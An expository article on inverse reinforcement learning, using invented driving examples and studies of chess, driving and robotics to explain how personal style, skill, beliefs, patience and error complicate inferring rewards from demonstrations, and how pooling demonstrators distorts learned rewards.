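# Personal style and individual differences in rewards learned from demonstrations

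## How a reward is inferred from people doing a labelled task

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what people want from records of what they do. The input is a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions, such as the log of a drive to work. The person whose behaviour is recorded is called the demonstrator. The output is a reward function, a rule that gives each situation and action a number, with higher numbers for what the demonstrator prefers. An engineer can give that rule to a robot or a route planner, which then searches for behaviour that scores well under it. Economists independently developed much the same mathematics, called dynamic discrete choice, and use it to forecast how people would respond to a change such as a new tax on cars.

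Demonstrations are usually collected under a task label, such as "drive to work" or "return the ball". The label may not specify everything the demonstrators care about. For years, one commuter may stay close to the car in front every morning while another hangs back, and both may arrive on time and unharmed. Personal style is one person's stable way of doing a task, chosen among ways that would all count as doing it. Anyone who fits a reward to such people's demonstrations has to decide whether to treat style as part of the reward or as error.

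People infer rewards from demonstrations because rewards are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but were not confident that they could assign a weight to each of these. In a footnote, they suggested that the true reward in driving is perhaps "personal happiness", which is very hard to express as a function of lane positions.

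A reward also carries over to new conditions better than a copy of the behaviour does. Arora and Doshi point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that a slight change in the environment can make copied behaviour unusable, while the preferences behind it still apply. The approach also works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, which improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

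### The decision problem

Most IRL methods model the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the person is in some state and takes an action, which leads, often partly by chance, to a new state. Each step also brings a reward, and later rewards count for somewhat less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there. For a commuter, the state might include the stretch of road, the car's speed and the distance to the car ahead. The actions are braking, accelerating and changing lanes, and much of the randomness comes from what other drivers do.

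In symbols the process is a list (S, A, T, r, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, r(s, a) is the reward, and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, is the discount factor that shrinks later rewards. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action adds what it brings now to what it makes possible later:

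Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × [average of V(s′) over the states s′ that may follow]

where V(s′) is the value of being in s′ and carrying on from there.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that collects the most of a given reward r, whereas IRL infers r from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for strictly optimal behaviour, where the task is to find the reward that the agent's actions maximise. Arora and Doshi's definition is looser and closer to practice. They start with a decision process without its reward and a set of demonstrations, and look for the reward that best explains the demonstrations.

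### From choices to a reward

"Best explains" needs some assumption about how rewards lead to actions, and strict optimality is a poor one for people. A driver who always took the single best action would leave the same gap in the same traffic every day, and no driver does. The usual replacement is the softmax choice model, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value:

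p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) ÷ [sum of exp(Q(s, b)) over all available actions b]

Each extra unit of value multiplies the odds of an action by e, about 2.72, so better actions are more frequent, but worse ones always have some chance of being chosen. The formula is the same whether an observer attributes the remaining variation to mistakes or to reasons missing from the record. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) brought a version of the rule for whole routes into IRL in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Gleave and Toyer (2022) called its successor the most popular formulation in the field in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that every such model of human choice is wrong to some degree, because people discount the future unevenly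 and dislike risk in ways that the standard formulas omit.

In an invented example, the task label is "drive to work", and the only choice is whether to tailgate the car ahead or leave a gap of 1, 2 or 3 seconds. Driver A's rewards for these four options are −10, 4, 2 and 0. Nothing comes after this choice, so the value of each option is its reward. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), the softmax rule in this special case becomes the multinomial logit, a standard model of one-off choices in economics. A's probability of choosing each option is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of all four exponentials, 62.99.

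| Option | A's reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailgating | −10 | 0.00005 | 0.0000007 |
| 1 second | 4 | 54.60 | 0.867 |
| 2 seconds | 2 | 7.39 | 0.117 |
| 3 seconds | 0 | 1.00 | 0.016 |

IRL works backwards from choices to rewards. Suppose an instrument logs 1,000 of A's drives, with a 1-second gap on 867, a 2-second gap on 117, a 3-second gap on 16, and no tailgating. For any candidate list of rewards, the softmax formula gives the probability of each choice, and the product of all 1,000 probabilities is the probability of the whole record. Maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the rewards that make this product largest, which here happens when the model's probabilities match the observed shares. Under the softmax formula, the difference between two rewards is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The estimated difference is therefore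 log(867/117), or 2.00, between the 1-second and 2-second gaps, and log(117/16), or 1.99, between the 2-second and 3-second gaps, compared with a true difference of 2 in each case.

The log gives a less precise estimate of the reward for tailgating. At A's rewards, tailgating would occur about once in 1.4 million drives, so the log contains no examples, and the likelihood keeps rising slightly as the candidate reward for tailgating falls. The log is evidence that tailgating's reward is far lower than the other three, but it is almost no help in deciding between −10 and −20. Fitting procedures often penalize large weights, which keeps the estimate finite, but its value then depends more on the penalty than on the driver's behavior.

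Real tasks have too many states for a separate reward in each, so many methods write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Each φ measures one thing about a state and action, such as a mile of motorway or a left turn, and the weights w have to be fitted. Ziebart and colleagues showed that the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight equals the amount of the feature in the demonstrations minus the amount that the current weights predict. If the drivers made 40 left turns and the current weights predict 60, the fitting procedure lowers the weight on left turns, recomputes the predicted routes and compares again. It stops when the two amounts agree for every feature.

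### Many rewards, one behaviour

Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour does not determine their reward. Adding 100 to all four of A's rewards leaves every probability in the table unchanged. The unit of reward is arbitrary too, because doubling the rewards and doubling the randomness of choice cancel out. Statisticians call such a quantity not identified, meaning that no amount of data can determine it without a further assumption. Many more rewards fit a sequence of choices, since a driver who moves into the left lane may like the lane or may want the exit it leads to. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows exactly which rewards fit. For any choice of a number v(s) for each state, the reward r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × [average of v(s′) over the states that may follow] produces exactly the observed policy π. With n states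 and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers and the policy supplies only n(k − 1), so n remain free. This is harmless for imitation, because all these rewards produce the same behaviour in the same environment. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation from learning what a person really wants, where the choice among these rewards matters a good deal. The choice also matters for prediction because, as Rawat and Rust explain, rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determines the reward up to an added constant.

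### One reward per label

The formulas contain a single reward, r, and don't specify whose it is. When several people give demonstrations, researchers usually fit one reward to all the demonstrations with the same task label. Ziebart and colleagues did so with 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. They recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks, cut it into about 13,000 trips, and learned what they called the drivers' "collective utility function" over 22 counts of road types, speeds, lanes and turns.

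Learning one reward for everyone is convenient partly because each person provides little data. After discarding unusable trips and holding back most of the rest for testing, Ziebart and colleagues had roughly 1,850 trips to learn from, or about 74 per driver. One person's trips also tend to cover a small part of the map. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this narrow coverage as a main reason to combine data across people, although their method still keeps a separate reward for each person. A single reward is also conceptually attractive. Abbeel and Ng took it as a founding assumption of reinforcement learning that the reward is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task. If so, one task should have one reward, and anyone who wants a machine to do the task needs only that reward.

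On taxi trips held back from the fitting, the most likely route under the shared reward covered 78.8 per cent of the distance the driver actually took, against 72.4 per cent for a rule that always predicts the fastest route. The remaining fifth could come from missing road features, chance, or differences in what the 25 drivers wanted, and an average over all of them does not separate these explanations. Ziebart and colleagues evidently thought drivers' preferences might differ, since they remarked that watching a single user would make it easy to personalise route recommendations.

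The assumption becomes doubtful when the label leaves a choice open and people choose differently. Abbeel and Ng's own driving experiment is an extreme case. One of them drove a simulated highway for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm fitted separate weights to each. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the "nice" style, which avoids collisions and keeps to the right where it can, and +0.234 for the "nasty" style, which hits as many cars as possible. The road, the car and the available actions were the same throughout, and "highway driving" would have been a fair label for all five styles. The experiment shows that demonstrations with the same label can produce fitted weights of opposite sign. It doesn't show how much real drivers differ, since one person drove in every style, and Abbeel and Ng's theory doesn't guarantee that the individual weights are right.

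One way to avoid this problem is to redefine the task. Tran and colleagues treat a task as matching one reward exactly, so commuters who weigh speed, cost and crowding differently are doing different tasks even on the same train line. This suits their purpose, because a planner who closes the line needs to know where each commuter will go instead. But under this definition the same task cannot be done in two styles, and there is no term for what the commuters have in common.

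Driver B takes the same road to work as A. B's rewards for tailgating and for gaps of 1, 2 and 3 seconds are −10, 0, 2 and 4. B therefore leaves 1 second with probability 0.016, 2 seconds with probability 0.117 and 3 seconds with probability 0.867, which are A's probabilities in reverse order. Both get to work, and neither tailgates. A typically drives one second behind the next car and B three, and a single reward fitted to both drivers would have to account for both gaps. Their rewards differ numerically, but if asked what driving to work requires, A and B might give the same answer and mention the gap, if at all, as a matter of taste. This leaves open whether they have one reward or two.

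## What personal style is, and how it differs from skill, belief and error

Whether drivers A and B have one reward or two depends partly on why their gaps differ. A may like to follow closely, have quick reactions, misjudge how long a car takes to stop, or have copied the habit from a parent and never thought about it since. In each case, the softmax formula gives a higher fitted reward for the 1-second gap.

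### Three conditions

A way of doing a task is a personal style if it is stable in the person, differs between people, and is a choice among ways that would all count as doing the task.

A style must be stable, so the one morning when A was late for a meeting and drove unusually close doesn't count as part of it. A can still act differently in different situations. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) points out that most chess research assumes that a player plays in one way throughout, whereas a player's style may depend on the opponent, the opening and the stage of the game. Similarly, a driver who leaves a 3-second gap in rain and a 1-second gap on dry roads, year after year, has a stable style, because the same rule links situations to choices. But every morning differs from every other in some respect, so with enough conditions some rule will fit any record of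 behaviour. The rule therefore has to predict drives that the observer did not use to find it.

A personal style has to differ between people, which rules out customs. British drivers consistently keep to the left, but that isn't any one driver's personal style. Whether a habit counts as a style depends on the comparison group. If everyone in A's town leaves a 1-second gap, A's gap is a local custom there, but it would become a personal style if A moved to B's town. A style doesn't have to be unique, and thousands of people may share A's.

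The choice condition is the hardest to apply. A person with a limp walks in a stable and distinctive way but cannot walk any other way. The "nasty" driver in Abbeel and Ng's simulator, who hit as many cars as possible, had alternatives, but most people would not count hitting cars as driving to work, so this is a different task rather than a different style. A has a choice if A could leave 2 seconds tomorrow without much effort and still get to work. A need not deliberate about the gap, notice it or approve of it, since drivers often misjudge their own style and people disown some of their habits.

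Chess is a difficult case for separating style from belief. A player who always plays the move he believes is best does not see himself as choosing among several good ways to play. Yet Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mixture of Masters* that champions with contrasting styles have succeeded at the highest level, such as Tal with his taste for attack and Petrosian with his solid defence. An observer can see that there are several ways to play for a win, and the definition used here takes the observer's view. As a result, a style may consist of a judgement about what works rather than a taste.

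### Recognising people who share a goal

Chess suits the study of style because the rules give everyone the same goal and millions of people leave complete records of their moves. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, tested whether a program could identify a player from the moves alone. They used games played on the website Lichess between 2013 and 2020, at 3 to 7 minutes per player, by people with at least 1,000 such games and a fairly steady rating. A neural network turned each game into a list of 512 numbers. Training made the lists from one player's games more alike and those from different players' games less alike. To identify an unknown player, the program averaged the lists from 100 of that person's games and compared the result with each candidate's average over 100 other games. It picked the right person from among thousands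 with 98 per cent accuracy, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

Some of this success comes from memory. Many players study a few openings and repeat them, and informed observers already use the opening moves to guess who is behind an anonymous account. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore also ran tests without the early moves, and *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* reports that their accuracy dropped when the first 15 or so were left out. An opening repertoire is a stable choice that differs between people, but it may reflect which book a player read more than what the player likes.

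Differences in skill may also have helped the program. The players' average ratings ran from 1,000 to 2,000, a range wide enough for the frequency of blunders to identify some of them. The network also worked on grandmasters after training on amateurs, which is better evidence that it found something besides strength. Differences are harder to find among elite players, though. Frisoni and colleagues studied ten of them, with between about 1,200 and 11,000 games for each, and explain that such players all command a broad repertoire and often converge on the same precise moves. If more skill leaves less room for style, part of what looks like style among amateurs is probably each player's particular weaknesses.

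The score of 98 is also weaker evidence that style is stable over time than it seems. McIlroy-Young and colleagues divided each player's games at random, so the known and unknown games came from the same years. A player who changed completely in 2017 would have had games from before and after the change in both sets.

A style is a pattern of frequencies, and this affects how to measure it. The usual score for a model of a chess player is the share of moves it predicts correctly. Sogliuzzo and Rautureau (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, object that this score penalises natural human variation. For example, a model that always predicts a 1-second gap for driver A is right on 87 per cent of drives, even though A's gaps vary. A model that leaves each gap exactly as often as A does is right on only 77 per cent (0.867² + 0.117² + 0.016²). Sogliuzzo and Rautureau instead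 compare distributions of moves, using a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, and can tell individual players apart this way.

*Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) takes this idea to its limit and defines a player's style as the probability distribution over the games the player produces. It sketches a proof that any two different styles have different "expected signatures", which are averages of certain quantities computed from the course of each game. The proposition is called "Style is identifiable", but it is about telling players apart, which is much easier than finding out what they want. This definition drops the choice condition, so a player who learns to stop losing knights acquires a new style.

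Driving gives similar results on a smaller scale. In *Automobile Driver Fingerprinting*, Enev, Takakuwa and colleagues (2016) had 15 people drive the same car through parking-lot manoeuvres and around a loop of about 50 miles in the Seattle area. When their program trained on 90 per cent of each person's data from all the car's sensors, it identified the driver correctly every time in the remaining data. With enough training data, data from the brake pedal alone gave high accuracy. Because everyone drove the same car on the same route, neither the car nor the route can explain the result, but drivers also differ in their legs and reflexes, which affect braking just as caution does.

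The observation is older than IRL. For *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues asked three people to fly the same flight plan 30 times each in a simulator, then derived an autopilot from the logs. They kept each person's logs separate because the three carried out the plan differently, even though it fixed what to do at each stage.

These studies give good evidence that people with the same stated goal act in different and recognisable ways, at least over the period of the recordings, but none tests whether the differences are choices.

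### Other reasons why people differ

Robotics researchers treat several causes of difference together, because a helpful robot has to adapt to all of them. In *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni write that a person's preferences in shared work can reflect capabilities, knowledge, intentions and preferred strategies. Inferring a reward requires distinguishing these causes, because some of them disappear when circumstances change. The way to separate them is to change one circumstance and see whether the behaviour changes too.

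**Skill.** A table tennis player who never plays a backhand may dislike the stroke or may be unable to play it. If the player produces good backhands when a match depends on them, the usual avoidance is a choice. If the player tries and misses, the cause is probably a lack of skill, although pressure makes some people play worse. Training is a second test, and it can show that an apparent preference was really a lack of skill. In *Does Anticipation Training Affect Drivers' Risk Taking?*, McKenna, Horswill and Alexander (2006) trained novice drivers to anticipate road hazards, and the drivers then took fewer risks in video-based tests. The training did not try to change how much danger they were willing to accept. Before it, they had apparently been taking risks they did not see, so an observer who fitted a reward to their earlier driving would have overestimated their liking for risk.

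**Bodily limits.** Changing the equipment can test whether a bodily limit explains a behavior. A short driver may sit close to the wheel and brake abruptly because of the pedal's angle, which can be tested with an adjustable pedal. Limits and preferences are not always clearly distinct. If a player can still hit a backhand but it hurts their shoulder, avoiding it is a sensible choice, and the reward should include the pain until the shoulder heals.

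**Beliefs.** Zhao and colleagues describe a person who unloads a dishwasher with a robot and insists on handling the glasses because they don't trust the robot with fragile things. This could be mistaken for a fondness for glassware, but a month without breakages might end it. Showing A how far a car travels before it stops would test whether A's short gap also depends on a belief. If A then leaves a wider gap, the short one rested at least partly on a mistaken belief about stopping distance.

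Where the reward is known, an observer can instead infer people's beliefs from their behavior. Rawat and Rust report a study of professional tennis in which the researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. They then used the directions in which servers aimed to infer how each server thought direction affected the chance of winning, and they attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs. Because the researchers assumed this reward, a server who simply enjoys hitting the ball down the middle would appear to have a false belief about serving there.

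**Planning horizon.** Two people can want the same things and differ only in how far ahead they look. Suppose that moving early into the exit lane lowers a driver's reward by 1 unit now and raises it by 2 units three steps later. For a driver with a discount factor of 0.9, the later gain is worth 2 × 0.9³ = 1.46 now, so the driver moves early. For a driver with a discount factor of 0.7, it is worth 2 × 0.7³ = 0.69, so the driver waits. An observer who assumes 0.9 for both will wrongly conclude that the second driver dislikes the exit lane or cares little about the gain. Changing the delay helps distinguish impatience from dislike of the lane. If the gain comes after one step, it is worth 1.4 to the impatient driver, who now moves early. A patient driver who dislikes the lane enough to lose 2 units by moving early still waits, because a gain of 2 units after any delay is worth less than 2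 units now.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study experts who share one reward but have different, unknown discount factors. Their example comes from intensive care, where some doctors take patients off a ventilator more aggressively than others. A doctor who gives more weight to immediate changes in the patient will do this even if all the doctors value the same outcomes. Yao and colleagues show that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors in a standard form of IRL, either no reward reproduces the experts' behaviour, or exactly one does (up to an added constant) and it may be wrong. The second case is worse because the reward fits perfectly, so the observer has no sign of the mistake. In their experiments with more than two experts, however, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so the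 behaviour often determined both the reward and the horizons.

This result depends on the assumption that the experts share a reward. If two doctors differ in taste as well as patience, the method can explain the difference only by patience. Patience can also meet the three conditions for a style. For example, Yao and colleagues mention a health app whose users can choose goals for less than a year, one to two years, or longer, and these users choose their horizon on purpose.

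**Habit.** A habit can persist after the reason for it has gone, as when a driver still takes a detour two years after the roadworks that prompted it have ended. An observer can test for a habit by removing the benefit of an action and seeing whether the person stops, or by interrupting the routine, for example with a new job in the same part of town, and seeing whether the old behaviour returns. A habit can satisfy all three conditions, since the driver could easily go straight on. IRL will assign a reward to the detour even though the habit is poor evidence of what the driver wants now.

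**Random error.** Random errors don't consistently favour one direction, but people differ in how much they err, and this distorts a fitted reward. Many versions of the softmax model include a "rationality coefficient" β, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value). With β = 1, driver A leaves a 1-second gap on 87 per cent of drives. A driver with the same rewards but β = 0.5 would do so on only 67 per cent. An observer who assumes β = 1 for both would infer that the second driver cares half as much about the gap.

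More drives cannot distinguish smaller rewards from a lower β, since halving either has the same effect on behaviour, but a known reward can. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues assigned people four known calibration rewards, estimated β from five responses to each, and used the estimate to infer an unknown reward. In their simulations, this gave better inferences than a default β, even when the simulated person had systematic biases that the model left out. They also found that overestimating β is much worse than underestimating it. When a person makes a poor choice, the probability that the model gives to that choice under the person's true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows, so the observer confidently rejects the true reward. The procedure assumes that people are as careful with an assigned goal as with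 their own.

### Two readings of the randomness

A's log contains 117 drives with a 2-second gap, and we can't tell why from the softmax formula alone. According to Rawat and Rust, economists and IRL researchers give different answers.

In the economists' reading, A's full reward for an action is r(s, a) + ε(a). The term ε(a) is a preference shock, meaning a passing reason that A can see and the observer can't, such as spray on the windscreen. A always takes the action with the highest total, so A's behaviour isn't random from A's point of view. If the shocks follow the type 1 extreme value distribution and are independent from one moment to the next, then to the observer, A's choices follow exactly the softmax probabilities.

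In the usual IRL reading, the policy itself is random. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is proportional to the policy's entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The best policy is again the softmax. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour, but they mention a result by Matejka and McKay that derives softmax choices for a single decision by using entropy to measure how much effort it takes to learn about the options. They also describe a third reading, from an early Bayesian form of IRL, in which the randomness is a failure to optimise.

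When a machine takes over from the person, it matters whether A's longer gaps are errors or responses to shocks, even though the record of A's drives is the same in both cases. On those drives the reward r averages 0.867 × 4 + 0.117 × 2 + 0.016 × 0 = 3.70, while a 1-second gap on every drive would give 4. If the longer gaps are errors, a machine that always leaves 1 second improves A's average by 0.30. If they are responses to shocks, A's average has to include the shocks, which makes it the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the rewards, log 62.99 = 4.14. The shocks average zero for any fixed action, so the same machine still gives A only 4, a loss of 0.14.

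More detailed records can help to choose between them. If A's longer gaps coincide with rain, the shock was spray, which can be added to the state. If A still varies when a simulator repeatedly presents an identical scene, the variation comes from A.

Personal style fits none of these readings well. The standard model assumes that shocks are independent over time, which Rawat and Rust call a restrictive assumption that researchers make to keep the computation manageable. A reason that is hidden from the observer but present every morning, such as a lasting dislike of being overtaken, violates this assumption. If a model gives A and B the same reward, A's shocks would have to favour the short gap nearly every day and B's the long one, a pattern that independent shocks do not produce.

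### Why behaviour alone cannot separate reward from irrationality

All of the tests above use some knowledge besides the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is unavoidable. They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, the policy π, and any pair with p(R) = π could explain it.

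The first step of the argument is that some planner connects any policy to any reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply output that policy. Observed behaviour therefore rules out no reward. B might keep a 3-second gap because B likes long gaps and drives competently, or equally because B likes short gaps as much as A does but reliably does the opposite of what would satisfy that preference.

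This problem is deeper than the one Cao and colleagues solved. Their proof that two different environments can determine a reward assumes the softmax rule. If the planner is also unknown, more environments don't help, because an agent that has the opposite reward and always acts against it behaves just like a normal agent in every environment.

The obvious reply is to prefer simple explanations, and most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper argues that this fails. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very short once the policy is given:

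- The person has no preferences and simply follows the policy.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever the policy says.
- The person hates doing what the policy says and is perfectly irrational.

A short program can build each of these explanations from the policy. Any explanation has to produce the policy anyway, so none of these can be much longer than the shortest one possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little length, so a sensible account of somebody's preferences is about as simple as one that gives them the opposite preferences.

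Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the sensible account is likely to be much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to contain the details of human bias. In one experiment they cite, thinking of the last digits of a social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify such facts for every situation. They present this last step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. An account can be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If something like goals and biases does produce human behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour may well include them. This objection does not apply to the reversed pair, which is about as short as the sensible one.

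A machine that acts on someone's behalf needs the person's reward as well as a prediction of their behavior, so two explanations with identical predictions can lead it to act differently. Given the two explanations of B, it would leave a long gap under one and a short gap under the other. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up by an author of the original paper, accepts that in physics two theories are equally good if they agree on every possible observation, because no data will ever change their relative probability and a physicist can use either.

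Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People evidently make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree, but not always. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to find out how few assumptions would be enough. In their motivating example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. An observer who assumes the student chooses nearly rationally cannot tell that the student misjudged the time. An observer who assumes the wrong bias, an excessive preference for immediate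 rewards, might infer that the student enjoys writing all night.

Shah and colleagues therefore had a neural network learn the planner from data, assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. As they point out, this assumption does not rule out the reversed explanation, so they needed another. In one version they assumed that the person is close to optimal, and in the other that the observer knows the person's reward on some of the tasks. They tested both on simulated agents with various biases who moved around a small grid. Learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this inaccuracy hurt the results far more than learning the bias helped. Their experiments suggest that the extra assumptions can rule out the reversed explanation in principle, but that learning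 an accurate enough planner is still hard in practice.

By this argument, whether an observer calls a difference in personal style a preference or an error depends on what the observer already assumes. An observer who assumes that everyone drives competently will attribute the difference between A and B to taste, while one who assumes that all commuters want the same thing will attribute it to a mistake by at least one of them. The data fit both readings. Changing the stakes or the information provides evidence only if the observer also accepts that people generally want a large prize and that a fact about braking distances changes A's beliefs and not A's tastes. Few people would dispute either assumption, but a method that infers style from demonstrations has to get them from a source other than the demonstrations.

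### Styles that a reward cannot express

Even a stable and freely chosen style may be impossible to express as a reward function, because the standard reward depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are tasks no such reward can express, including some in very small decision problems.

For example, suppose a driver passes through two stretches of road, each with a left and a right lane. The driver likes staying left and staying right equally, and likes changing lanes less. Suppose also that the state records only the stretch of road. Call the rewards for left and right a and b on the first stretch, and c and d on the second (after discounting). The two consistent drives earn a + c and b + d, and the two mixed drives earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the two consistent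 drives cannot both earn more than the two mixed ones, whatever the four numbers are. An IRL program will still return four numbers for this driver, but they will misdescribe the style.

The remedy is to add the present lane to the state, so that a small penalty for changing lanes expresses the preference exactly. Other styles require the state to record more history. Suppose a commuter likes never to take the same route twice. If the state is only "at home, about to leave", a reward can either favour one route, which the commuter will then take every day, or make all routes equal, which permits repeats. The state has to record which routes the commuter has already used, and with ten routes this multiplies the number of states by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

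## One reward for everyone, or several

Suppose an engineer has logs of 1,000 drives by A and 1,000 by B. The simplest approach is to ignore who was driving and fit one reward to all 2,000 drives, as Ziebart and colleagues did with their taxi drivers. The result is a pooled reward, a single reward function fitted to several people's demonstrations.

### One reward for two drivers

Neither driver tailgates, so the calculation can leave that option out. In the simplest version, the reward has one feature, the length of the gap in seconds, with a weight w:

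r = w × gap

Each extra second lowers A's reward by 2 units and raises B's by 2, so their weights are −2 and +2. The fitting procedure adjusts w until the model's average predicted gap equals the average in the logs. A's average gap is 1.15 seconds and B's is 2.85, so the average over all drives is 2 seconds. Setting w to 0 reproduces this average because it makes the three gaps equally likely. The fitted model therefore predicts a 2-second gap on a third of drives, although A and B left one on only 12 per cent.

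The engineer could instead fit a separate number for each gap, and the model would then match the observed shares exactly. The last column of the table shows the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each actual choice, so numbers closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Model | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, one weight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −1.10 |
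| Pooled, a number for each gap | 0.441 | 0.117 | 0.441 | −0.97 |
| A's own reward | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | −0.44 |
| B's own reward | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 | −0.44 |

The pooled model with a number for each gap fits better than the one-weight model, but it misrepresents what the drivers want. The logarithm of 0.441/0.117 is about 1.33, so the model's reward for the 2-second gap is about 1.33 units lower than for the other two. Yet neither driver likes 2 seconds least. Each gets 2 units from it, and the average of their two rewards is 2 for every gap. A machine that maximises the pooled reward will always choose a gap of 1 or 3 seconds, which gives one driver 4 units and the other nothing.

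Pooling causes a further distortion when one kind of driver is more common. With two drivers like A for each one like B, the average gap falls to 1.72 seconds and the pooled weight is about −0.44, whereas the true weights (−2, −2 and 2) average −0.67. Averaging people's behaviour gives a different result from averaging their weights because behaviour responds less and less as a weight moves away from zero. Moving w from 0 to −0.44 shortens the average gap by 0.28 seconds, but moving it from −1.56 to −2 shortens it by only 0.09. A machine that maximises the pooled reward will also leave 1 second every time, as it would if the data included none of B's drives.

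The one-weight reward thus describes a fictional driver whose average gap equals the group's. The reward with a number for each gap equals the logarithm of how often the group chose that gap, plus a constant. When A and B supply equal numbers of drives, the one-weight reward happens to equal the average of their two rewards, because their weights are opposites, but the reward with a number for each gap still differs from that average.

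### When one reward is enough

Pooling is right when people share a reward and their behavior differs only by chance. More drives then give a more precise estimate of the same weights. Pooling also does no harm where people agree. Both drivers avoid tailgating, and the combined log is better evidence of this than either driver's log alone.

A pooled reward can also be good enough for forecasting a group. A planner forecasting how many drivers will leave each gap next month can use the shares of 44, 12 and 44 per cent without telling the drivers apart. But the forecast can fail when the options change. Suppose a new law bans gaps under 2 seconds. The pooled softmax model divides the drives between the remaining gaps in their old proportions, so it predicts a 2-second gap on 21 per cent of drives. But A would leave 2 seconds on 88 per cent of drives and B on 12 per cent, or 50 per cent overall.

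The error comes from treating lasting differences between drivers as independent preference shocks. Under that assumption, drivers who can no longer choose the 1-second gap have no special preference for the next shortest one, but real drivers like A do. Rawat and Rust mention a recent model of people reading serialised fiction that allows for hidden differences between readers, and the pricing advice drawn from it depends on those differences. Free access helps readers who are willing to pay a lot get through the weaker episodes, and can increase what they buy later.

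### One reward, unequal reliability

One way to explain B's behaviour while keeping a single reward is to give each demonstrator a separate rationality coefficient β, so that careful drivers' demonstrations count for more. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, cite similar methods by Beliaev and others that estimate each demonstrator's expertise.

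This is sensible when people differ in skill. If B had A's tastes but made more slips, B's gaps would be more scattered, a low β would describe them well, and the fit would rely mainly on A's drives. It works badly when people differ in taste. With a shared weight of −1, a β of 2 reproduces A's behaviour exactly, but B would need a β of −2, which describes somebody who reliably avoids what they want. If β can't be negative, the best fit for B is 0, which describes somebody who picks gaps at random.

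The average log-likelihood of this model is −0.77, much better than −1.10 for the pooled weight. The opposite model, in which B is the expert and A drives at random, scores exactly the same, so the engineer can't conclude from the fit that A is an expert and B a novice. If there are two drivers like A for each one like B, the model with A as the expert fits better, and an engineer who relies on it would mistake the majority's taste for the task itself and the minority's taste for incompetence.

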